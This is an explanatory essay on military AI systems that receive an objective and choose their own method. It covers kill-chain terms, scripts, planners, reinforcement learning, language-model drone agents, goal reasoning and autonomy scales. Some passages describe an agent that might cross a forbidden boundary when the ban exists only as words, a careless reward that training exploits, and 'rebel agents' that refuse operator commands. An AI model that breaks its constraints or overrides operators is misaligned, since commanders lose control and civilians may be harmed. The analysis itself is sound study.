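# Military AI that is given an objective and chooses its own method

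## Objectives, constraints and methods: the basic terms

Armed forces can give a machine a task in two ways. People can write the steps in advance, or they can state the result they want, set some limits and let the machine work out the steps. Suppose an officer has a small camera drone, and an enemy column may try to cross a nearby river during the night. The officer could specify the steps ("fly these twelve points and photograph each") or the result ("keep this river crossing under observation until dawn").

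By setting the twelve points, the officer has decided where the aircraft goes, in what order, what it does there and when the job is over. If fog covers point seven, the aircraft takes its photographs there anyway. If the column crosses while the aircraft is at point nine, nobody sees it, and the fault lies with whoever chose the points. The machine determines only small matters, such as how to correct for a crosswind.

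With the river order, the officer has decided only that the crossing should stay in view until dawn. The aircraft chooses where to fly, how high, and what to do about the fog, so the officer does not know beforehand which path it will take. On a quiet, clear night the two orders might produce much the same photographs, but the results will differ when something happens that the officer did not foresee.

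An *objective* is the result a person tells a system to bring about, here an unbroken view of the crossing. A *constraint* is a limit on how the system may pursue the objective, such as an area, a time window or a forbidden action ("do not fly over the far bank"). The *method* is the sequence of actions the system takes to pursue the objective. The system may set itself *sub-goals*, which are intermediate results that nobody explicitly asked for, such as getting below the cloud. In a *scripted system*, people wrote the response to each foreseen situation in advance. Under *goal-specified autonomy*, people set the objective and the constraints, and the system selects the method.

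Much of the safety of these systems depends on their constraints. In the Second World War, German submarines fired torpedoes that steered towards the sound of ships' propellers, and two submarines sank when their own torpedoes circled back and hit them. In response, as Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018), the German navy required torpedoes to travel 400 metres before their homing mechanism could switch on. This constraint left the objective unchanged but ruled out one disastrous way of pursuing it.

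Later weapons had more elaborate limits. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes LOCAAS, an American weapon designed to hunt for missile launchers on its own. It could search an area of 62 square miles and attack only what matched a library of approved targets. The Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders worried that it would strike the wrong target, especially in larger areas or longer searches.

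The distinction between scripts and objectives is not always clear. "Fly to point four" is a small objective, and the autopilot selects the rudder movements that achieve it. The passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination. So it helps to ask, for each part of a task, which choices people made beforehand and which they left to the machine, since the answer is likely to differ between parts.

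### Automatic, automated, autonomous

The usual terms are less precise. In *Army of None*, Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, sorts machines by how they get from sensing to acting. An *automatic* machine reacts directly to what it senses, as an old mechanical thermostat does when it turns on the heat in a cold room. An *automated* machine weighs several inputs under rules, as a programmable thermostat does with the temperature, the hour and the day of the week. A trained user who knows the inputs and settings should be able to predict what it will do. People tend to reserve *autonomous* for machines sophisticated enough that users understand the task but not necessarily how the machine will perform it.

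Scharre adds that researchers often call these autonomous systems "goal-oriented" because the user sets the goal and the machine has latitude in reaching it. In Scharre's example, the passenger in a self-driving car can name a destination and ask for no accidents, but cannot list every stop and lane change beforehand, since nobody knows where the traffic will be. Engineers could program each movement in advance for a closed track with no other cars or pedestrians, but that car would be of little use anywhere else. Similarly, an officer gives the river order because it is hard to write a route around fog that has not formed yet.

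"Autonomous" does not quite mean "goal-specified", and Scharre's own use of the term has changed. In a chapter of the NATO volume *Autonomous Systems* (Williams and Scharre, 2015), Scharre gives self-driving cars as an example of *automated* machines, and notes that some people reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn, or whose behaviour nobody could predict directly from the code. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre reports that people disagree about whether to call a complex rule-based system with goal-oriented behaviour autonomous or automated.

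By 2018 Scharre had concluded that the distinction between autonomous and automated machines lies mainly in the user's mind. A machine seems autonomous until its user has a good mental model of it, and then it seems merely automated. Scharre gives the example of a "learning" thermostat at home. The night before the family returned from a summer holiday, Scharre set it online to 70 degrees Fahrenheit, but they came home to a house at 84. The thermostat was not broken. It had gone back to its energy-saving setting because its hallway sensor had detected no movement.

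The thermostat surprised its owner even though it followed a rule that people wrote, so surprise is a poor test of whether a machine chose its own method. A script can surprise a user who has forgotten it or never understood it, and a goal-seeking machine may behave predictably in familiar conditions. The difference between scripted and goal-specified systems is whether people or the machine chose the steps.

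Scharre also points out that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless unless one names the task. Some US fighter aircraft, for example, carry a system that takes over the controls and pulls the aircraft up if a disoriented pilot is about to hit the ground. The system is autonomous for that task, but the pilot flies the rest of the mission.

### The kill chain and the person in the loop

For a strike, the tasks come in a recognised order. The *kill chain* is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The version in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* runs as follows:

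- **Find:** detect something that might be a target.
- **Fix:** confirm what it is, and locate it precisely enough to attack.
- **Track:** keep sensors on it. If they lose it, the crew may have to go back to fixing or even finding.
- **Target:** choose the desired effect and the weapon, check the law of war, the no-strike list and the likely damage to civilians, and obtain approval to engage.
- **Engage:** confirm that the target is hostile, send the order to the weapon's operator and strike.
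- **Assess:** find out whether the strike had the desired effect.

The "target" step can take longest because it has the most requirements to satisfy, but the whole chain can still be short. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the times for one strike in Baghdad on April 7, 2003. A report placed Saddam Hussein in a particular neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. At 2:48, a B-1 bomber changed course to attack, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater.

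Either a person or a machine can perform many of these steps, and the *loop* terms describe the person's role. The loop is the machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person *in the loop* must approve each action before the machine takes it. A person *on the loop* can only supervise the machine and stop it. When the person is *out of the loop*, the machine runs from launch to finish without human involvement. The same machine can move between these categories. Scharre's robot vacuum cleaner has a person on the loop while someone is home to retrieve it from the bathroom, but the person is out of the loop once the house is empty.

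The time available to react limits how much control a human on the loop has. Scharre compares the role to a steering wheel in a self-driving car, which is a real safeguard at low speed with an attentive driver but gives only an illusion of control at highway speed in dense traffic.

For weapons, terms such as "human in the loop" refer to particular steps of the kill chain. In the Pentagon's scheme, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a weapon has a human in the loop if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. This category includes "fire and forget" missiles because the operator chooses the target, even though the missile then homes in on it without further guidance from the operator.

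### AI agents

An *AI agent* is a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, that runs in a loop with tools and memory so that it can plan and act towards a goal. In this loop, the model takes a step, reads the result and picks the next step. (The phrase "human in the loop" refers to something else.) The tools might be a search engine, a code editor or the controls of another program.

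The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) describes several such projects at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One was a two-year competition in which teams built agents to find and repair software flaws. According to DARPA, the agents found and fixed real flaws in publicly available code, sometimes faster than human teams.

A machine can work from an objective without being an AI agent. A self-driving car, for example, can do so without a language model. Agents widen the range of objectives that people can delegate. An officer can state an objective in ordinary sentences, and it can involve office work, such as drafting a plan or searching a database, as well as flying.

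### Permission to use force and choice of method

Much of the public argument about military AI is about whether a machine may use force without a person's approval. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. On that view, the most important question is whether people still make the decision to strike.

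People often confuse whether the machine chooses how to pursue its task with whether it has permission, but either can be true without the other.

A land mine has permission to act but no choice of method. The soldiers who lay it give up control over when it explodes, which may be years after the war has ended. The mine selects nothing and explodes when something crosses its sensor's threshold. Scharre, in the NATO volume, compares it to a toaster: both work by very simple switches and leave the person out of the loop once they are active, but they differ in how much harm they can do.

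The river aircraft chooses its own method but has no permission to use force. It carries a camera and no weapon, and it works out its own path all night. If it also carried a missile and a person had to approve each shot, the aircraft would choose its method as freely as before, and the person would decide only whether to fire.

Official American definitions are based on the permission question. The Congressional Research Service explains that they depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less on how sophisticated the technology is. The directive behind these definitions excludes mines and unarmed platforms, so it covers neither the mine nor the river aircraft.

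The two questions are hardest to separate when a weapon chooses its target. Picking which launcher to hit is both a decision about force and a step in pursuing the weapon's objective. Scharre writes in *Army of None* that "freedom, not intelligence" defines an autonomous weapon, and that freedom is largely the freedom to search an area and choose a target there. A weapon can have that freedom and still follow a script. LOCAAS was meant to compare its sensor data with its library and attack if the two matched. People had written that response in advance without knowing which launcher would trigger it. LOCAAS would therefore have had full permission to strike but a rather narrow choice of method.

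Planning software can choose far more of the method than LOCAAS could, even if it has no power to fire. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (2026), one expert describes commanders asking AI to decide what to use against a set of targets and then to build the kill chains. The same expert points out that planning ordinarily involves many people with different expertise, which builds in checks and balances, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how the AI reached its decision. An officer can still approve every strike, but approval at the end of the process does not by itself replace those checks.

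*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) notes that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Part of the reason is plausibly that people merge permission with method. Both ideas appear in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (Bondar and Mande, 2026). It describes the autonomy that future weapons will need in terms of method, where a person gives the system a goal and the system plans its own route, finds the target and chooses how to strike. It judges that nobody has fielded this from end to end, though Russia has come closest. But the definition it proposes for the Pentagon's rules is based on permission, and covers any system that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. LOCAAS is an autonomous weapon under that definition, but software that plans an entire air campaign is not, as long as a person approves each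 strike.

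## How a scripted machine and a goal-seeking machine decide what to do

Engineers have four common ways to turn what a machine senses into actions: they can write rules by hand, give the machine a planner that searches for a sequence of actions, train it with rewards, or hand the job to an AI agent. Most real systems combine several methods. For example, a drone may get its destination from an AI agent and keep level with hand-written rules. The differences between the methods show up mainly when something unexpected happens, and the river crossing is a convenient test.

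Suppose four camera drones have to watch the crossing from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. At the start of each hour, every drone takes one of five posts. From post A, a drone looks straight down on the crossing and has an 80% chance of spotting a column that crosses during the hour. The chance is 50% at posts B and C, and 30% at D and E, which are further away. The cameras succeed or fail independently, except that a second drone at the same post doesn't improve the chance. A drone loses a few minutes of watching when it moves between posts, and no drone may fly over the far bank.

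With five choices for each of four drones, there are 5⁴ = 625 ways to place them in any one hour, and 625¹², or about 3.6 × 10³³, possible schedules over twelve hours. A computer that checked a billion schedules every second would need about a hundred million billion years to check them all.

The natural choice is to leave drones at A, B, C and D all night. The chance that all four cameras miss a column is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 3.5%. At 11 p.m., fog settles over post A and blocks the view of any camera there until morning.

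### Rules written by hand

The oldest way to write such rules is a *finite state machine*, a set of states with transitions between them. A drone's states might be "fly to post", "watch", "go home" and "land". Each state runs its own code until an event, such as arriving at the post, moves the machine to another state. Factory robots still mostly worked this way in 2024, according to *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024).

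Designers have to write every transition between states. If they write only the planned order of events, a disruption leaves the robot stuck or sends it back to the beginning. To let the robot recover from anything at any point, they can connect every state to every other, but ten states then need 90 transitions. Or they can send all failures to one extra state, where the robot inspects the situation and picks where to resume, but they still have to specify how it picks.

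A *behaviour tree* organises the same kind of rules so that they are easier to change. The software repeatedly runs through the tree from the top, and each branch returns a status of running, succeeded or failed. Some branching points run their branches in order until one fails, and others try them in order until one succeeds. A drone's tree might amount to "if the battery is low, go home; otherwise, if you are not at your post, fly there; otherwise take photographs". Because the software checks the battery on every pass, a low battery can interrupt the photography. The textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) describes a robot that loses its grip on a ball while putting it down. The robot abandons that step and goes back to picking up the ball, or to looking for it.

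Behaviour trees are widely used. According to *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026), Nav2, a popular package that steers mobile robots around obstacles, uses them.

The river script has rules for low batteries, lost radio links and high wind, but nobody thought to write one for fog. The drone at post A takes its photographs on time. They are blank, but the "take photographs" step reports success because the camera worked, so the drone hovers there for seven hours. The other three drones carry on as before, and the chance of missing a column in any hour rises from 3.5% to 17.5%. One more rule ("if the picture is blank, go to post E") would have prevented this, and the programmers can add it in the morning.

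### Searching for a plan

With a *planner*, people describe the available actions and the machine works out which to take and in what order. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the machine can take it, effects, which are the changes it makes, and usually a cost. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck in Paris and a package that has to reach London. The precondition of the "drive" action is a road between two cities, and its effect is to change the truck's location. The plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload.

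A simple planner searches for a plan by trial and error inside its own model. It starts from the present state, tries each action whose preconditions hold, computes the state that would follow, and repeats this until some chain of actions reaches the goal. If several chains reach it, the planner picks the one with the lowest total cost. Better planners do the same with many shortcuts.

Jeff Orkin programmed the enemies in the 2005 video game *F.E.A.R.* His paper *Three States and a Plan* (2006) describes a soldier, an assassin and a rat that all get the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The soldier patrols a warehouse and opens fire when the player appears. The assassin sticks to a wall, then jumps down and attacks with its fists. The rat just patrols, because none of its actions can kill anyone. The designers gave the characters different lists of actions instead of writing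 a routine for each one.

Orkin's team had used state machines in an earlier game. Late in its development, they decided that characters should turn on the light when they entered a dark room, and they had to revisit the state machine inside every goal. With the planner, they could have added one action ("turn on lights") and one precondition for walking into a room (the lights are on), and every plan that involved walking would have accounted for the change.

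For the river job, the planner's model contains the five posts, the chance of a sighting at each, the penalty for moving and the ban on the far bank. When the fog arrives, the chance of a sighting at post A drops from 80% to zero, so the planner searches again and moves the drone from A to E. The chance of a miss is now 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 12%, the lowest that four drones can achieve from the remaining posts.

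The planner can find this without examining all 10³³ schedules because, in this simple version, one hour affects the next only through the penalty for moving. It can work forward an hour at a time, comparing each of the 625 placements with each of the 625 that could follow it. The night has eleven changeovers, so this takes about 4.3 million comparisons, which a laptop can do in seconds. The number of schedules is a good reason not to write them out by hand, but it is a poor guide to how hard the problem is for a computer.

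But the planner can respond to fog only if its model includes visibility and some sensor reports it. If the designers left visibility out, the planner would keep sending a drone to post A all night, as the script did, because it chooses its plan only from possibilities that people described to it.

Planning software has run real machines for decades. In May 1999 NASA's Remote Agent software took control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. It received high-level goals from Earth and produced detailed plans on board, according to the abstract of a talk in Stanford University's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision* (2000). A software bug interrupted the experiment, so the team asked Remote Agent for a new plan and let it fly the spacecraft for six more hours. In *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a team member estimates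 that people on the ground would have needed days to finish the tests without the software.

### Learning from reward

In *reinforcement learning*, engineers write a reward instead of rules or a list of preconditions and effects. For the river job, the reward might be one point for every minute the crossing is in view, minus a thousand points for a collision. Simulated drones start by moving more or less at random. Over successive simulated nights, the training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that actions that led to more points become more likely. The engineers then stop the training and load the network onto the real drones. The trained network is a *policy*, which takes in data from the cameras and instruments and outputs the next move.

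If the engineers have frozen the policy, it is as fixed during the mission as any script, and the same input produces the same preferences among actions. The difference lies in where the responses came from. People chose the reward, and training found the responses that earned it. So nobody wrote the method, even though it was settled before take-off. (Training will find whatever earns points, so a careless reward causes trouble of its own.)

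The drone's behavior in fog depends on what the simulator included. If fog closed posts on some of the training nights, the policy has probably learned to leave a post when the view goes grey. If it never did, the network still outputs a move. The drone might go to post E, or it might stay where it is all night because the grey blur happens to produce the same output as calm water. The engineers can't find out which by reading the network, as they could with a script, so they have to test it in fog.

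Researchers have used this approach for jobs similar to the river one. *MultiUAV-Plat* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work in which drones learned to divide up targets and find paths around moving obstacles at the same time. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, is doubtful about wider uses. Her example in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) is a system that learns from simulated commanders which battlefield information matters. It could work in theory, but it would need huge amounts of clean, standardised data that probably do not exist.

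### Giving the job to an AI agent

An officer can give an AI agent the river job in a sentence: "Keep this crossing under observation until dawn, and stay off the far bank." The language model breaks the order into sub-goals and pursues them in its usual loop of acting and checking. In Davidovic's example, an agent directed to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" might set sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions, then reorder them when a new radar track appears.

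Davidovic argues that people had to program the goals of earlier systems in advance. An operator could ask for an alert when something crossed a perimeter, but could not say halfway through an operation that finding a hostage was now the priority. This slightly understates what planners can do, because they accept a new goal at any time if someone can express it in the planner's vocabulary. A commander cannot tell a planner to find a hostage if nobody put "hostage" in that vocabulary, but a language model does not have this restriction.

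Zhang and colleagues, who work at China's National University of Defense Technology, set out the loop formally. At step t, the agent uses the instruction T, its current observation Oₜ and its memory Mₜ to produce the next sub-task qₜ and a short chain of commands Cₜ. Each command names a drone, an action and the details of that action. The drones carry out the chain, the agent updates its observation and memory with the results, and the loop starts again at step t + 1. The chains are kept short so that the agent observes its surroundings again before it has gone far wrong.

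The checking matters because a drone can carry out every command without completing the task. It may stop too far from its target or search only half of an area. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues gave their agent 1,500 tasks in plain language, including searches and patrols, with 3 to 30 drones available. It completed 57.9% of them, compared with 30.6% for a simpler agent that alternated between reasoning and acting without the extra structure.

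An agent that examined the pictures every hour would notice the blank ones from post A. It could then set itself the sub-goal of restoring the view. It might try flying below the fog, look up the forecast, or send the drone to a spot that wasn't among the five listed posts. The best view might well be from over the far bank. If the ban on flying there exists only as words in the instruction, it works only if the model follows it every time. The drone design in *PEACE* (2026) is more reliable in this respect because separate software checks every motion command against the safety constraints.

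*PEACE* also calls the language model far less often. The model writes the whole plan once, ordinary software carries out the steps, and the model is called again only if a step fails. This avoids the delays and errors of keeping a language model in constant control. But the software may count a photograph of fog as a success, in which case it doesn't call the model and the drone hovers over post A until morning. An AI agent can fail the same way the script did if its designers choose the wrong moment for it to check its progress.

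Agents are also less consistent than scripts or ordinary planners. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) gave six language models control of ten simulated drones and ran each mission ten times from an identical start. In one mission, the drones had to cover a rectangle of 400 by 300 metres, and a planning tool was available to compute their positions. GLM 4.7 succeeded in all ten runs. GPT-5.2 succeeded in two, because it often got the drones into position but then failed to land them and switch them off. Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded in seven runs with the planning tool and none without it. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones would presumably do better. But the variation between identical runs comes from how language models generate output, so it may not disappear as they improve.

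It makes sense, then, to let the agent interpret the order and leave the planning to a planner. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested the interpretation step in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*. They took goals that video-game testers had written in informal English and had six language models translate them into the standard input language for planners. Every model translated more than 92% of the goals correctly. The remaining errors are a problem because a planner will pursue a mistranslated goal as efficiently as a correct one.

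Language models can now also make plans. Corrêa and colleagues gave them 360 planning problems, including puzzles, lifts and deliveries. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234 and the much older GPT-3.5 solved none. The conventional planners could solve some of the problems in seconds on a single processor, while the language models needed vastly more computing. Unlike the conventional planners, a language model may also return a plan that does not work, so Corrêa and colleagues had to check every plan with a separate program.

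### The formal contrast

A script can be written as

a = f(o, s)

where o is what the machine observes, s is the state it is in, a is the action it takes and f is the set of rules. People fixed f before the mission. If they want different behaviour, they have to rewrite it.

A goal-seeking system can be written as

p* = arg max E[V(p)], over all plans p that satisfy C

C is the set of constraints, and V(p) measures how well plan p meets the objective. E[V(p)] is the *expected value*, the average of V(p) over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. "Arg max" means "the plan that makes this largest". People supply V and C, and the system finds p*. In the river job, V for a given hour is 1 if the drones spot the column and 0 if they miss it, so the expected value is the chance of spotting it. Before the fog, the best placement gave a 96.5% chance. Once the fog has closed post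 A, the same placement gives 82.5%, and moving one drone to E raises this to about 88%. If the officer then learns that post D has a better view than anyone thought, changing one number is enough to change the system's behaviour.

The second formula is an idealisation that goal-seeking machines approximate, some of them rather loosely. Many planners, including the ones that Corrêa and colleagues tested, stop at any plan that works rather than looking for the best. A language model does not calculate the expected value of each possible schedule, even when there are only ten. A frozen policy applies a fixed function f during the mission, although training chose that f by increasing the expected reward.

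The two formulas also put the constraints in different places. The river script never sends a drone over the far bank because no rule sends one there, and its programmers may never have considered it. A system that maximises V will use the far bank if the view is good, unless C forbids it. *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics*, a 2014 paper from the US Naval Research Laboratory (Roberts, Vattam and colleagues), separates hard constraints, which must hold at all times, from soft ones, which the machine should satisfy if it can. An officer who delegates the river job has to say whether staying off the far bank is a hard or a soft constraint, which would never come up with a script.

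### Thermostats, missiles and chess programs

A thermostat follows a script, even though it seems to have an objective, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees. That objective belongs to the person who set the dial. The thermostat's designers linked every temperature reading to a single response, turning the heating on or off. If someone leaves a window open, the thermostat keeps the heating on all night, because it has no other action to compare with this one.

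A homing missile is harder to classify as scripted or goal-seeking because its path depends on how the target turns, so nobody can know it in advance. But many missiles steer by a rule called proportional navigation, which turns the missile at a rate proportional to how fast its line of sight to the target is rotating. Engineers wrote this rule, and the missile follows it without comparing possible paths, so its steering is scripted even though nobody could list every path it might take.

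A chess program is goal-seeking. Its programmers wrote the rules of chess, a way of scoring positions and a method of search. The program compares lines of play and picks the move that scores best. The programmers could hardly have supplied the moves themselves, since a good program beats the people who wrote it. It works in a tiny world with an unambiguous objective. Many programs play their opening moves from a stored list, so a program can start a game scripted and become goal-seeking after a dozen moves.

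A script with ten thousand branches is still a script, because people wrote every branch. Whether ten thousand is a lot depends on the job. If only the weather changes on the river, each of the five posts is either clear or foggy, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible situations. A script with 32 branches could name the best placement for each one and, apart from the small penalty for moving, do as well as the planner. If each of the four drones can also be at one of four battery levels, and it matters which post each drone is at, the number of situations rises to 32 × 256 × 625, or 5.12 million. If each branch handles one situation, ten thousand branches cover about 0.2% of that total, which includes only the situations that somebody thought of.

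### The objection that every program follows rules

The 32-branch script suggests an objection to distinguishing machines that follow a script from machines that choose their method. If a table can replace the planner, perhaps the planner was only a compact way of storing the table. The planner's search procedure is code that people wrote, and a neural network is arithmetic. On this view, the distinction makes no sense, because a computer's program and inputs determine what it does.

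This is correct as a description of computers. A planner and its model do fix a response to every situation the model can represent, and in principle someone could print out all the responses. David Aha, who led much of the Naval Research Laboratory's work on goals, makes a similar concession in *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018). If designers could give a machine a complete table of which goal to pursue in every situation, it could look up the goal without any reasoning. Aha is interested in settings where nobody can feasibly write such a table.

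This practical limit answers the objection. People can read, debate and approve a list of responses before the mission if the list is short enough. An officer can quickly check 32 placements, but nobody will check five million, so the officer has to approve the objective, the constraints and the model instead, and trust the machine with the rest. Orkin similarly says that older techniques could have produced any single behaviour in the game *F.E.A.R.*, but the combinations had become unmanageable. With AI agents, the list may not exist even in principle. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, observe that an agent comes up with new actions as it reasons towards its goal, so designers cannot specify them all beforehand.

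One way to distinguish a scripted machine from a goal-seeking one is to consider whether its designers could work out its response to a given situation without running it. Whether they could have listed its behaviour is a slightly looser test, because the answer depends on how much time and money they have, and a homing missile fails it on a literal reading, since it has endless possible flight paths. The designers could work out the missile's response with a pencil. For a chess program, they would have to carry out the search themselves, which would take far too long. For an AI agent, they could not do it at all, and running the agent twice in the same situation might produce two different responses. The difference between scripted and goal-seeking machines is therefore one of degree, but it is very large at the extremes.

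### When the machine revises the goal

In all of the examples above, a person sets the objective and it stays fixed. *Goal reasoning* is the study of machines that can change the objective itself, and not only the sub-goals that serve it. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013) explains that in most other research, people tell the machine what goals to achieve and perhaps how to divide them into sub-goals, but don't give it a way to decide which goals it should pursue.

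In the workshop volume edited by Aha and colleagues, Robert Bobrow and others describe an early simulation that shows why it is useful for a machine to change its own goals. A car turns a corner on ice and begins to slide. An ordinary controller keeps trying to follow the route, so it turns the wheel further and the car crashes into a building. A second controller suspends the goal of following the route and tries to regain control instead. The car misses the turn, stops safely beyond the ice and plans a new route from there.

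Aha's group calls this process goal-driven autonomy and divides it into four steps. When the machine makes a plan, it also predicts what it should observe after each action.

1. It compares what it observes with what it expected.
2. If they differ, it looks for an explanation.
3. It forms a new goal if the explanation calls for one.
4. It chooses which of its pending goals to send to the planner next.

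The group tried this on a small unmanned submarine in Chesapeake Bay. Such vehicles can be out of contact for weeks, so they may be unable to get new instructions. The submarine had to survey an area, as it would when searching for mines, while a simulated vessel passed nearby. If the vessel made only engine noise, the submarine registered something unexpected and continued its survey. If the vessel also emitted sonar pings, the software classified it as a hostile craft searching for the submarine and adopted the goal of retreating to a safe point. When the pings stopped, the submarine resumed its survey. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated runs and all six runs in the water.

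The researchers had written the rule that pings mean retreat, so the change of goal was scripted and the machine worked out only the route. A more ambitious program from the group, which flew simulated combat drones, also relied on rules to determine when to switch goals, such as when a missile approached or a better target appeared. In 200 simulated battles of four aircraft against four, it beat a program built with the help of former fighter pilots 165 times and lost 5.

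Roberts and colleagues list five ways a machine can respond when events depart from its plan. In the river example, it can adjust its expectations and accept a worse view, repair the plan by moving one drone, or make a new plan. It can also put the goal off until the fog lifts, or drop the goal and form another, such as watching the roads that lead to the crossing. Only the last response gives up what the officer asked for. That might be an excellent idea, but the officer may have needed to know the exact minute the column crossed, for reasons nobody told the machine.

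Aha calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained". Most of these systems obey their operator. They consider other objectives only when the operator is out of reach, and only within what the operator intended. Aha also sees a use for what the group calls rebel agents, which could object to a command or refuse it even when the operator is present, for example because they have information that the plan will fail. In Aha's view, further research was needed on how to guarantee that a machine's new goal fits its commander's intent in a situation that nobody predicted.

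## Measuring how independent a system is

*Operational independence* is how much a system decides for itself, over what range of choices, and for how long without a person. A drone that leaves a foggy river crossing to watch the roads is more independent than one that hovers there until morning, but it is harder to say by how much, or to compare either drone with a missile. Engineers have been trying to measure operational independence since the 1970s. This matters in practice because the Pentagon requires extra approval for many of the weapons it classes as autonomous.

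### Ten levels, four functions and three axes

The best-known scale comes from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, and described ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. In outline, the levels are:

- Level 1: the person makes every decision.
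- Levels 2 to 4: the computer offers options or recommends one, and the person decides.
- Level 5: the computer acts if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer acts unless the person stops it in time.
- Levels 7 to 9: the computer acts, and may or may not tell the person afterwards.
- Level 10: the computer decides everything, including whether to act at all.

Level 5 corresponds to a person in the loop and level 6 to a person on the loop. From level 7 upwards the person is out of the loop.

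The scale measures who makes the final decision, but not how much there is to decide. The land mine and the river aircraft both rank near the top, although the aircraft makes hundreds of choices and the mine makes none.

Sheridan later helped to split the single ladder into several scales. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions, so that designers can decide which to automate and how far: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each can be anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. If each had ten levels, there would be 10,000 possible profiles instead of ten. At the river, the cameras might aim themselves and software might pick out vehicles, while an officer decides where each drone should go and the autopilot takes it there. Three of the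 four functions are then largely automatic, but the machine has chosen very little of the method.

Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist, scores automation and human control separately, whereas both schemes above make it easy to assume that more automation means less control. He argues that designers should aim for high levels of both automation and control. The river aircraft could have both if it plans its own flight but the officer can see the plan and change the order at any moment.

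From 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a series of workshops at which government laboratories, military users and contractors tried to agree on a common measure of autonomy for unmanned vehicles. The resulting *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007) has three axes: the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the environment, and how far the system can operate without people. *Characterizing Unmanned System Autonomy* (Huang, Pavek and colleagues, 2007) presents the framework as a tool for working out what autonomy a robot needs and evaluating how it performs.

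ALFUS can distinguish the mine from the river aircraft. Both operate without people, but the mine scores close to zero for mission complexity. When fog sets in, the aircraft's environment becomes more complex even though its software has not changed. For reasons like this, the ALFUS group renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability".

Using several axes complicates the measurement. NIST acknowledges that the axes overlap. Fog, for example, makes both the environment and the task of watching a river more difficult, so it may count twice. Anyone who wants a single score also has to decide how much weight to give each axis, and a navy and a mine-clearing unit would probably choose different weights.

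### Why the Defense Science Board gave up on levels

The Defense Science Board, which gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, went further and recommended abandoning levels altogether. Its task force report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and concluded that they were not much help to designers.

Rating a whole vehicle's independence with a single number can be misleading, partly because the vehicle's functions can be at different levels at once. A drone may hold its altitude without help while a person approves each photograph it sends home. The division of work also changes during a mission, since landing, searching and striking call for different amounts of supervision.

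The task force was more worried about how the levels affected engineering. Sheridan had meant them to describe how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment. The armed services had instead treated them as goals, with development plans that aimed for the next level up. Engineers then concentrated on what the computer could do alone and neglected how it would work with its operators. According to the Defense Science Board, this led to brittle designs that needed extra staff to make up for their shortcomings. Talk of levels also added to commanders' fears of machines with no limits, although the task force held that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is.

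The task force proposed examining each design from three angles instead of using levels. Designers would consider which people the automation serves, from the operator of one vehicle up to the mission commander, and how the division of work changes during a mission. They would also make explicit the trade-offs they usually make without noticing, such as the one between optimality and resilience. A system tuned to expected conditions performs better while those conditions last but fails more abruptly when they change.

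This is a good argument against using levels to plan development, but a weaker one against using them to describe systems. The three angles help an engineer divide the work, but they don't help a minister who wants to know which of two weapons decides more for itself.

In 2012 the Defense Science Board counted any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, which would include landing an aircraft automatically. Its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) is stricter and classes systems that follow prescriptive rules, with no deviations, as merely automated. An autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action to accomplish goals", using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation.

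The definition needs both *select* and *compose*. To select is to pick one of the available options, and to compose is to put those options together. LOCAAS, a weapon meant to attack whatever matched its library, would have selected a target but composed nothing. The river planner composes schedules from five posts that people listed, while an AI agent that finds a sixth post has composed something nobody listed.

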